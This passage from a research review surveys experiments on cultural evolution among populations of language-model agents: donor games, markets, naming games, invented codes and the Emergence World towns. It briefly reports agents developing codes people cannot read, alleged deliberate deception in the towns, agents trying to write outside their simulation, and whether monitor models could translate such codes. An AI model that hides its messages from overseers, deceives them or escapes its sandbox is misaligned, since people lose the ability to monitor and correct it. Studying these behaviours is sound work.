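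Unlike *TerraLingua*, these experiments meet the usual standard for cumulative culture, which is improvement beyond what one learner reaches alone. But Cook and colleagues had a program pick the best agent of each generation as the demonstrator, and their main comparison is with learning in a single lifetime, which does not show how much of the improvement came from that choice.

### Ten generations of the donor game

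Edward Hughes, who worked on both of these projects, next studied selection among language models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve copies of one model play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round the program paired the agents, and one member of each pair decided how much to give the other, who received twice that amount. The agents would finish with 10 units each if nobody gave anything, and with an average of 30,720 after twelve rounds if everyone always gave everything.

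No agent met the same partner twice, so recipients could not return a gift directly, but giving could still build a donor's reputation. Donors saw what their partner had last given, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on, going back up to three rounds.

The richest six agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and were told to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. The researchers did five runs of ten generations for each of three models.

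Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average wealth rose over the generations, GPT-4o's fell slightly, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's improved little. In the best run of each model, the share that agents gave away grew by about 4.4% per generation for Claude and 1.2% for Gemini, and shrank by 1.7% for GPT-4o. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to open with a gift of 40%, and one in the tenth planned 62%. A first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to open with 20%, and one in the tenth planned 6%.

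Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude's wealth grew sharply in only three of its five runs. Average donations in the first generation were 50%, 53% and 54% in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation must start above some threshold, though five runs are weak evidence for one.

In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of their partner's units. Claude's populations became even richer, although their agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

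It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that the newcomers' changes may have tended in one direction regardless of selection. Claude's new agents were frequently more generous than the survivors they learned from, while GPT-4o's were frequently less generous, and that alone would push the two populations apart. In Claude's best run, survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in six of ten generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's. Six is close to what random survival would produce. The agents also knew the rules, including that the best half would survive, so they could reason their way to a new strategy without selection.

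The donor game shows that repeated learning can move different models in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that the survival of the richest agents caused this. A version in which a random half survived would have helped to separate the effects of selection from those of learning.

### A market with a neutral control

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included such a control in a different experiment. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered an arithmetic question that involved multiplying five-digit numbers in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task.

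Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged agents one unit for each token they wrote, whether or not the answer was right. The program replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one. To make the new agent's prompt, it picked one of the five most profitable survivors and asked the same model to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

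The neutral condition had no money. The program removed two random agents per round and rewrote the prompts of randomly chosen members of the population. Agents in every condition did not know the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, which ruled out strategic reasoning as a cause. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Original agents with descendants at the end |
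|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Agents initially lost money at about the same rate in both markets. With fines, the average agent was 37% accurate and lost about 215 units a round, after counting the 100 units earned per answer. With charges, the average agent wrote 309 tokens and lost about 209 units a round. To break even, an agent had to answer correctly 80% of the time in the market with fines, and write no more than 100 tokens in the market with charges.

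In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 points without being rewarded, apparently because rewritten prompts tended to encourage more working. The rise was not statistically significant across ten runs (p = 0.12), but it was large enough to change the estimated effects of selection. Accuracy rose by 57 points under the fines, but it ended 27 points higher than in the neutral condition. Under the charges, it fell by 27 points and ended 57 points lower than in the neutral condition, because selection also counteracted the tendency for accuracy to rise.

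Even this subtraction is imperfect, because the neutral condition replaced two agents per round while the market with fines replaced only 0.74 on average. Prompts in that market went through fewer rewrites, so comparing it with the neutral condition probably understates the effect of selection. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection. The exception is the increase in token use in the market with fines, which did not differ significantly from the neutral condition.

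Random removal alone left only about seven of the twenty original agents with descendants, so the loss of lineages alone is not evidence of selection. Many more lineages were lost in the market that charged for tokens, where the entire final population descended from one original agent in eight of ten runs.

Accuracy collapsed in that market even though no rule penalised it. A model that writes out its working uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes, and token use and accuracy were strongly correlated across agents (r = 0.82). The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so selection did not create it. By removing agents that wrote a lot, the market also removed the more accurate ones. Prompts from its last rounds included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

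Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they expected this link between length and accuracy. Their agents never communicated, and the software did all the copying. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection can act on prompts without any agent intending it, but weaker evidence about markets in which agents trade and verify each other's work. It also does not resolve the donor game results, which came from different models and a different task.

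### Competition between fixed strategies

Another way to exclude biased alteration is to prevent any alteration. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The models turned the strategies into programs, which did not change after that.

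Populations of twelve agents then went through a Moran process, a standard model in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to replace others, until only one attitude remained. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of winning would equal its starting share, so the neutral baseline needs no separate experiment.

When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. Without selection, it would be expected to take over in 33%, so selection worked against it in every case. With GPT-5.4 Mini's standard prompt, for example, cooperators earned 3 points a round from each other, while aggressive agents earned just over 1 from anyone because their partners stopped cooperating.

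Mistakes weakened this selection. When 10% of moves flipped at random, aggression won between 14% and 40% of runs from an equal start. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, it won up to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

### Copying successful users

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved from pairs to larger groups. They simulated 512 people, each with an AI assistant running Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each person told their assistant to be either Collective (prioritising the group) or Selfish. As in the previous study, the models wrote strategies in advance and turned them into code.

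After four games, each user compared results with a random peer and copied that peer's model and attitude with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(π_peer − π_own))

where π is a payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. A user copied an equally successful peer half of the time, and copied a peer with the highest possible payoff 73% of the time if their own was the lowest. Users also switched model or attitude at random on rare occasions. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with 100 runs for each game and group size.

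In the public goods game, the program doubled all contributions and divided them equally among the group. In the collective risk game, at least half of the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the common resource game, players harvested a stock that recovered only if enough of them limited their harvest. Welfare in this table is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

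| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The public goods game shows why group size matters. A contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back 2/n of it in a group of n. A contributor therefore loses half a unit in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64, although in both groups everyone gets 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. Small groups also differ more in composition. If half of all users are Collective, on average one in sixteen groups of four consists entirely of Collective users, while a group of 64 almost never does. Users in these all-Collective groups earn more than most other people and attract imitators.

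If payoffs had no effect, random switching would keep the share of Collective users at 50% on average. Compared with that baseline, selection hardly changed attitudes in two of the three games with groups of four. In the common resource game, it mostly changed which model users chose. Gemini ended up with 84% of users, split almost evenly between Collective and Selfish, because its strategies in groups of four preserved the resource under either instruction. Gemini did badly in groups of 64.

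Zúñiga Bolívar notes that cooperation succeeds in pairs but fails in studies of large groups, and leaves this apparent conflict unexplained. One likely reason is that an agent in a pair can stop cooperating with a partner who defects. In the groups, players saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not punish a defector without hurting everyone. The result also depends on how strong selection is, although larger groups remained riskier at the other strengths Willis and colleagues tried. Real users may exert weaker selection by staying with a familiar assistant even when a neighbour's earns more.

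### What a score leaves out

Selection preserved useful knowledge when agents needed it to score well. The fines in the arithmetic market made scores depend on knowledge, as did the rewards for reaching the right goals in the experiments by Cook and colleagues. Such selection requires a reliable check on the result, which is easier to arrange for arithmetic than for advice or prose.

Selection spread harmful variants in two ways. The score based on token charges left out accuracy, and the agents that saved money were worse at their job. In the large groups, the score accurately recorded what each user gained but left out the harm that user did to everyone else. A better test of individual performance would have fixed only the first problem, since the Selfish assistants did earn more for their owners.

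Willis and colleagues suggest that reputations, communication and limits on what agents may do could help large groups cooperate. The donor game gives some support for reputation, since cooperation among Claude's agents increased less when donors could see only one step into the past. Another possibility is to select rules for the whole group. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents learn from the results of others and also propose norms and vote on them, and the program announces the winning norm to everyone. Whether a good norm emerges still depends on the models' own tendencies and on the wording of the prompt.

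Strong selection can also make later correction harder because it reduces variation among the agents. In the market that charged for tokens, an average of 93% of the final agents descended from a single original prompt. If such a market also began to fine agents for wrong answers, few careful agents would be left to copy. Recovery would depend on rewriting to introduce new variation. In the neutral condition, rewriting tended to make answers longer and more accurate.

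## How agent groups form shared words and conventions

Unlike a skill such as multiplication, a word is useful to an agent only if other agents understand it. On the German wikis, "R4" and "#4" were equally good labels, as long as the next reader would recognise the one used. A convention is a shared way of naming or doing something where another way would have served as well. The wiki agents could see many earlier choices on a single page. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied the harder problem of how a group comes to agree when its members meet only in pairs and nobody sees the whole group.

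### A naming game with four agents

The standard model of how agents come to share words is Luc Steels's naming game. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006) reduced it to a few rules. A population has to name an object, and at first no agent has a word for it. In each game, two agents meet at random, one as speaker and the other as hearer.

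- The speaker says one of the words it knows for the object, or invents one if it knows none.
- If the hearer doesn't know the word, the game fails and the hearer adds the word to its list.
- If the hearer knows the word, the game succeeds and both agents delete all their other words.

Here is one way the game could go with four agents.

| Game | Speaker and hearer | Word | Result | Agent 1 knows | Agent 2 knows | Agent 3 knows | Agent 4 knows |
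|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | bal (new) | Fails | bal | bal | – | – |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | kip (new) | Fails | bal | bal | kip | kip |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | bal | Fails | bal | bal | kip, bal | kip |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | kip | Fails | bal, kip | bal | kip, bal | kip |
| 5 | 3 to 1 | bal | Succeeds | bal | bal | bal | kip |
| 6 | 2 to 4 | bal | Fails | bal | bal | bal | kip, bal |
| 7 | 1 to 4 | bal | Succeeds | bal | bal | bal | bal |

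Luck decided game 5, because agent 3 knew both words and could have said "kip" instead. That would have left three agents with "kip" and one with "bal". Under these rules, a word with a three-to-one lead goes on to win 83% of the time. Under neutral copying its chance would be 75%, equal to its share. The naming game favours majorities slightly more because every success wipes out rival words.

The group always agrees eventually. From any state, there is some positive probability p that one agent will speak twice to each of the others, using the same word every time. Each hearer learns the word in the first game if it doesn't already know it, and has dropped all its other words by the end of the second. This takes 2(N − 1) games in a group of N, or six in a group of four. The probability that the group still disagrees after k runs of 2(N − 1) games is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero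 as k grows.

In simulations by Baronchelli and colleagues, the number of games a group of N agents needed to agree on a word grew as N^1.5. A group 100 times larger therefore needs 1,000 times as many games, or ten times as many per agent. For most of that time, agents collect competing words and most of their games fail. Then one word takes over quickly. The number of games in this takeover grows only as N^1.25, so in a larger group it takes up a smaller share of the process and looks more sudden.

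People behave similarly. In a blog post, Baronchelli (2026) recalls an experiment that he and Damon Centola published in 2015. They paired people, asked them to name a face, and rewarded them when they chose the same name. One name took over when anyone could be paired with anyone, but different local names could persist when people were paired only with certain others.

### Language models in the naming game

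Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model. The program repeatedly paired two agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from the same list of ten, shuffled every time. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

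The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own points and showed it its last five games, including both players' choices and its score. The prompt did not mention a group or explain how the program chose partners. The researchers also supplied the letters used as names, so the agents chose names rather than inventing them.

All four models reached full agreement. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 rounds of the whole population, while Llama 2 took longer. Agreement also emerged in groups of 200 and with 26 letters.

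The agents' agreement is not very surprising, since they earned points for matching. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that Steels had already shown in 1995 that such rewards produce conventions. Group size did not prevent agreement, which is more surprising because in experiments by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, most models stopped agreeing once groups became too large. One likely reason for the difference is that the agents in those experiments read a list of everyone's choices, which grew with the group, while an agent in the naming game reads roughly five games regardless of group size.

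Critics objected that data leakage, in which a model repeats its training data, would produce the same results. Flint Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), partly by citing new work on how groups differ from single agents. Leakage could well explain why agents match their partners, because descriptions of such games are public, but it explains less well why groups prefer some meaningless letters over others.

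### A preference that appears only with experience

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, so the letters were not interchangeable. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups settled on "A" because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start. But with a ten-letter list that left out "A", Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference on their first move, and their groups still favoured particular letters.

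The researchers traced this effect in Llama 3.1, using only the letters Q and M. On its first move, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After one game, it almost always kept its letter if the two agents had matched and switched to its partner's letter if they had not. Averaged over the equally likely histories, it chose M 48.7% of the time on its second move.

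The preference appeared on the third move, when M's share rose to 56.3%. By then, some agents had failed twice, once with each letter. These agents returned to their first letter 85% of the time if it was M, but only 45% of the time if it was Q. Agents that had succeeded once and then failed dropped Q 94% of the time and M 84% of the time. Each agent that stays with M makes M a better choice for its later partners, so the small difference grows.

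The uneven response to two failures is a property of the individual model. A researcher could find it without a group by giving one agent invented histories, which is how the team measured it. Interactions in a group produce the mixed histories that bring out the preference, so a test that asks a model for its first choice will miss it. Baronchelli's comment in City St George's *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* that "Bias doesn't always come from within" is true of an agent with an empty memory, but not of this uneven response.

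### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. Earlier theoretical estimates of the share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 10% to 40%, and the share was about 25% in an experiment with people.

The thresholds for language models varied far more widely. In Llama 3, committed agents making up 2% of the population, or one agent in 48, were enough to overturn the weaker letter. In Llama 2, the highest threshold was 67%, a majority of the population. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. In general, the group's preferred letter was harder to overturn.

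These thresholds depend partly on the time allowed. For most models, the researchers counted a convention as overturned only if this happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The agents also remembered only five games. A group with longer memories, or with a written record such as a wiki page, would probably take longer to forget its old convention.

### Large groups become predictable

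In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, tested how group size affects the outcome. They used four models and eleven word pairs, such as "her" and "his", chosen because earlier work had found language models to be biased about them. "Misalignment" in the title means that a group's preference differs from a single agent's.

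Running thousands of language models would have taken too much computing, so the team simulated them. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can have only 1,365 histories. The team extracted each model's probability of choosing either word after every history, then had simple programs choose words using those probabilities. In smaller groups, the simulations closely matched games between actual models.

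In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there had been none. Llama, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay" when tested alone, but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Groups running Qwen or Phi settled on "her" and groups running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies.

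Larger groups settled on the favoured word more reliably. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest group size shown, then in 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. A few chance matches early on can establish either word in a small group, but they mostly cancel out in a large one, so the average tendency decides the result.

The researchers express this in an equation for a population so large that chance no longer matters:

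dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory contains history k. The first term counts agents that leave history k when they play again. The second counts agents that arrive at it, where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i ends up with history k after meeting an agent with history j. The equation has no random term, so the same starting point always leads to the same result.

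The group size at which only one of two words can become the convention depends on the model and the words. The threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Large Llama groups sometimes failed to agree, as with "old" and "young".

*In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that above this threshold the shared word is no longer a norm, because repeated runs cannot produce a different one. It is still a convention in the sense that the other word would have worked equally well. This makes transmission harder to identify, because two large groups of the same model could settle on the same word without any contact, and an observer might wrongly conclude that one had learned from the other.

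The opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues seem to show the opposite. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the models' own bias tended to weaken as the group grew, while the majority's influence stayed the same or increased. Large groups were therefore at least as likely as small ones to keep a majority that went against the bias. Much of the difference comes from how the experiments start. Naming-game agents begin with empty memories, so a mild preference can decide which majority forms, whereas the opinion experiments measured how agents respond to an existing majority.

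### From choosing names to inventing them

In more recent experiments, agents had to coin the words themselves. Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, showed agents artificial images of alien creatures, rocks and objects. Two agents at a time saw the same image, and each made up a word for it. The software then reported whether the words matched, and each agent revised its vocabulary.

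With five agents and five images, the first success came in round 35 and the last failure in round 165. Two agents needed about 16 rounds on average to reach 95% agreement on three images, while twenty agents needed about 4,572 for ten images. Each agent in the group of twenty therefore played roughly 46 rounds per image, compared with five in the group of two.

The software also linked each coined word to the English words whose numerical representations were closest to the image's. People could get a rough idea of what a word meant only because the researchers had built in this dictionary.

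*KoAGE* (2026) gave groups of four agents concepts for which Korean speakers had already coined a word, and recorded whether the agents agreed on a name of their own. Newer models did this far more often than older ones.

| Model | At least two agents shared a name | All four shared it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 95% |
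| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95% |

*KoAGE* also has a human baseline, which most such experiments lack. When GPT-5.6 Sol groups agreed on a name, they had built it the same way as the Korean speakers 68% of the time. A single copy of the model that saw only a description of the concept did so 58% of the time. With 19 concepts, the margin of error is too wide to show that the groups were closer to people than the single copy was, but both often built new words as people do.

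### Codes under time pressure

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models would develop something closer to a language than a name for a single object if they had a reason to be brief. Simon Kirby, who modelled iterated learning, is one of the researchers.

Their main task concerns a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by three of the researchers, describes a Veyru that has fallen ill on Earth. A stranger can see its symptoms but doesn't know how to treat it, so he phones a doctor who knows the treatments but can't see the patient. The Veyru gets worse while they talk. When agents repeat the task many times in these two roles, any code that replaces a long description saves time in every later round. In another task, agents have to spot the differences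 between what each of them sees.

The agents started with ordinary language and developed codes that people could not understand. Parts of a message had their own meanings and could be recombined (compositionality), and agents could form new words from existing pieces (morphological productivity).

Agents developed new codes only when they were under pressure to be efficient, ran on strong models, and had a "postmortem" stage between attempts in which they could agree on conventions. Newcomers actively learned existing codes from seeing them in use, and weaker models could learn codes that they could not have created.

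Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, "previously attested only in humans". The claim about current models' potential is reasonable, since a weak model that learns a strong model's code gains something it could not reach alone, but passing on a finished code is only a first step towards cumulative culture. The claim that only humans had shown such evolution is harder to accept, because the agents trained by Cook and colleagues had already shown it, although they were not language models.

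### New languages or compressed English?

A code can be unreadable to outsiders and still translate directly into English. If two engineers agree that "7b" means "close the valve and wait for the pressure to drop", an outsider will need only a glossary to understand them.

*GlossoGen*'s codes had more structure than a list of abbreviations, but structure alone does not make a language. Nobody would call the wiki labels R1 to R5 a language, yet even they are compositional, in that each combines a letter with a number, and productive, in that an agent that knows them could write R6 correctly without having seen it.

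The postmortem is stronger evidence of the link to English. Agents can negotiate conventions there only in a language they already share, which at the start is the human language they were trained on. *GlossoGen*'s results are therefore best described as new codes that agents built with the help of English and that later users could learn without it.

In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of small neural networks that had never seen human language. Two networks, a speaker and a listener, look at a scene with several objects. The speaker produces one symbol, and the listener has to pick out the object it refers to.

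At first the symbols mean nothing. Each agent learns how well every symbol fits every object, and as a speaker it prefers symbols that fit the target much better than anything else in the scene:

score = fit to the target − best fit to any other object

Suppose the target is dark red and a light red object is also present. A symbol that fits the two objects at 0.9 and 0.8 scores only 0.1. A symbol that fits them at 0.7 and 0.2 scores 0.5, so the speaker is more likely to use it. (The program uses a smooth approximation of this formula.)

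The agents learn by adjusting their weights after each game. If the listener chooses correctly, the speaker becomes more likely to use that symbol again. If not, the speaker changes nothing, while the listener learns which object the speaker meant and learns to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. In the naming game, too, only the listener changes after a failure.

The populations developed shared symbols for colours, everyday scenes and celebrity faces. The researchers measured agreement as the probability that two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene. The more a population agreed, the easier its language was to learn. These agents still depended on human data because the faces and scenes came from photographs, and for two of the four data sets, a network already trained on images processed the photographs first.

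Words that agents invent can be as easy for people to interpret as words taken from a human language. *AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes work by researchers in Brussels and Namur in which agents invented words for 37 kinds of data, including wine chemistry and NASA measurements of distant planets. People could find out what each word meant because it corresponded to a typical pattern in the data. English-based codes offer no such link when agents change what ordinary words mean.

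Brevity doesn't arise by itself either. People tend to use short words for common things, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) lists this pattern as one of the mismatches between early neural agents' codes and human languages, and describes how researchers removed such mismatches by adding suitable pressures. *GlossoGen*'s need for time pressure is consistent with these findings.

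### The towns of Emergence World

Agents sometimes coin expressions when nobody has set them a language task. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026), an article in El País, describes an experiment by the New York company Emergence. For its report *Emergence World 2*, released in September 2026, the company ran eight simulated towns for 16 days. Each town had ten agents, 34 or more locations, over 120 tools, real news and New York's weather. Seven towns each ran on one model, and the eighth mixed several.

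The agents in these towns also had memories and an internal currency, and they could vote and amend a constitution, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). A phrase that saved explanation could therefore stay useful for days. The best-known example is "the ledger remembers", a warning that the record of an agent's actions would count for or against it later. Agents used it about 5,000 times, or roughly 31 times per agent per day if it stayed within one town.

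Other phrases had more technical meanings. In the GPT-5.5 town, "clean null" meant that an agent had checked for a signal and found none (863 uses). In the Claude Opus 4.8 town, "name-first" meant putting one's own name to a claim (1,065 uses). In the mixed town, a "cold read" was an independent check to settle a dispute (1,472 uses).

The researchers also measured the share of messages that they could not understand.

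| Model running the town | Messages the researchers could not understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Nearly 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | More than 40% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Under 5% for almost the whole run |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Under 5% for almost the whole run |

The Grok 4.3 town collapsed on the fourth day.

These figures depend on the reader as well as the text. An outsider would also fail to understand many messages between hospital staff or programmers, so 50% is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for groups like these. Baronchelli distinguishes several causes of the difficulty, including compressed messages and shared metaphors, which have a meaning to recover, and technical jargon that refers to nothing clear and so has none.

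One agent running on an Anthropic model wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". According to Baronchelli, "cold hands" was one town's term for independent reviewers, so the agent presumably meant that the paper went through three independent reviews and improved after each.

A town of agents could become hard to follow partly because its model writes dense English, even if the agents learned nothing from each other. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse several English constructions that take more effort to read, including rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, and clauses that omit "that", as in "the file the agent opened". The effects differed between models and were smaller in essays than in conversations.

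A group of agents can coin a slogan and repeat it thousands of times while its messages stay readable. SmarterArticles attributes "the ledger remembers" to an agent running on Mistral's model, and the Mistral town was one of the easiest to understand.

The differences between models are large, but Emergence ran each town only once. The ten agents in a town constantly read one another's messages, so one early metaphor can affect all that follow, and the thousands of messages can't be treated as independent observations. The naming game shows how much luck can matter in small groups of identical agents. A gap as wide as 55% to 5% probably reflects the models to some extent, but the order of Gemini, GPT and Claude could easily change in another run.

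*AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) summarises a Northeastern University news report in which linguists found less slang in the mixed town, where agents ran on different models. This is plausible, because copies of one model share associations and may guess what an unfamiliar metaphor means. But the same caution applies here, since there was only one mixed town, and "cold read" was more common there than "clean null" or "name-first" were in their own towns.

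### Which names spread

*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a far larger record, which gives better evidence of what makes a name catch on. It traces names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network.

Agents coined many names in all these settings, but few became shared, so anyone who studies only the famous phrases will overestimate how readily agents adopt new language. Agents were more likely to use a name the more they had been exposed to it, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined the name. In the towns and on the social network, agents adopted shorter names more often.

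The link between exposure and adoption is consistent with the proportional copying on the German wikis, but it does not prove that exposure caused adoption. Agents near the coiner of a name may need it for the same task, and a useful name appears more often because more agents use it. Short names may also be names for common things.

Names that spread through a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, which many agents needed to discuss at once. In one town, agents coined a burst of new names after trying to write outside their simulation. This suggests that agents coin names when they have something new to coordinate, though this is only one case.

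Price and colleagues then ran experiments with objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents still introduced labels for them, and separate populations settled on different ones. Since nothing about the objects favoured any label, the differences must have come from each group's history. This is consistent with the finding that large groups always choose the same word, because those groups chose between two given words, and a model's slight preference can decide such a choice. Agents that invent their own labels have many more possibilities, and chance has more influence on which ones the group considers.

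Differences between these populations show that agent groups can develop local conventions, but not that the groups are becoming less like people. People also invent many words that never catch on, and different human communities also settle on different names.

### The "secret language" in the press

Some headlines went much further than the research. El País announced that agents had invented a language "to shut humans out", and Euronews published *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). A similar story appeared in 2017, when Facebook researchers trained chatbots to negotiate and then adjusted them because their wording was drifting away from human language. Press coverage included the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017).

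Baronchelli thinks the Emergence results show that agents can develop shared expressions, but not that they invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations. According to SmarterArticles, Tony Thorne, who directs a slang archive at King's College London, read the transcripts and compared them to *Finnegans Wake*, a very difficult book that still draws on English.

The headlines claim that agents invented new languages and that they did so to hide their meaning from people. *GlossoGen* gives the first claim some support. Its researchers describe new languages that people cannot understand, but they put the agents under pressure to be brief and gave them a stage for agreeing on conventions. The claim about intent needs different evidence, such as agents writing more obscurely when they believe that people are reading. El País also reports episodes of deliberate deception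 in the Emergence towns, but an agent can deceive in plain English, and saving words is enough to explain a shorthand.

Agents' messages can cause problems when they are hard to understand, even if the obscurity is unintentional. Satya Nitta, co-founder of Emergence, says in a quote published by SmarterArticles that observing agents is not the same as understanding them. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluations used a common message board, where shared commands helped them coordinate, according to Baronchelli. Schmidt Sciences notes that a person cannot take over an agent's role if the agent's earlier messages make no sense to anyone else.

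If a new agent can learn a code by watching others use it, as *GlossoGen*'s results on newcomers suggest, a monitoring model that reads the same messages from the beginning could probably learn the code and translate it for people. Weaker models could learn the codes too, so the monitor might not need to be as capable as the agents it watches.

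## Training on machine-made text and the effect of keeping human text

Agents in these groups picked up words by reading them, and the words lasted only as long as some text still contained them. Training can make such a habit more permanent by building it into a new model's weights, and that model's output may then train its successors. Researchers disagree about whether this loop must end in model collapse, a loss of variety or quality, and much of the dispute is about what happens to the human text in the meantime.

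### How one model's output trains another

In the simplest kind of distillation, training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable. A richer kind trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. The student can also generate the training text itself while the teacher only supplies probabilities, so a teacher can influence a student that never trains on the teacher's text. Developers distil mainly because a small student costs less to run.

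In self-training, a model produces text, a person or program usually discards the worst of it, and the model trains on the rest. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) write in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* that developers also generate data where real data are scarce or private, as with health records.

Machine text on the public web can enter training data without anyone deciding that it should. Estimates of how much there is vary because they count different things. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% for August 2026 includes pages that AI only edited. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected a month earlier. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm Graphite looked only at articles and listicles, sorted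 by publication date, and found that about half of the new ones were written primarily by AI.

Graphite also found that this share had hardly moved since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth after January 2025 (8.1 percentage points a year) than in the two years before (4.6). Both findings can be true, because if machines write a steady half of new articles, their share of all articles online still rises towards half as new ones accumulate. This does not explain the faster growth, which may have more to do with pages that are not articles.

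These routes can form a loop. Wu and colleagues point out that a student model's output may reach the web and later help train its teacher.

### Repeated fitting of a bell curve

A simple example with two-parameter models shows how variety can disappear. Suppose the formality scores of human texts follow a bell curve. The first model estimates the mean and the variance (how widely the scores spread) from 100 human texts, then generates 100 texts from its estimated curve. The second model fits its own curve to only those generated texts, and each later model does the same with the previous model's output.

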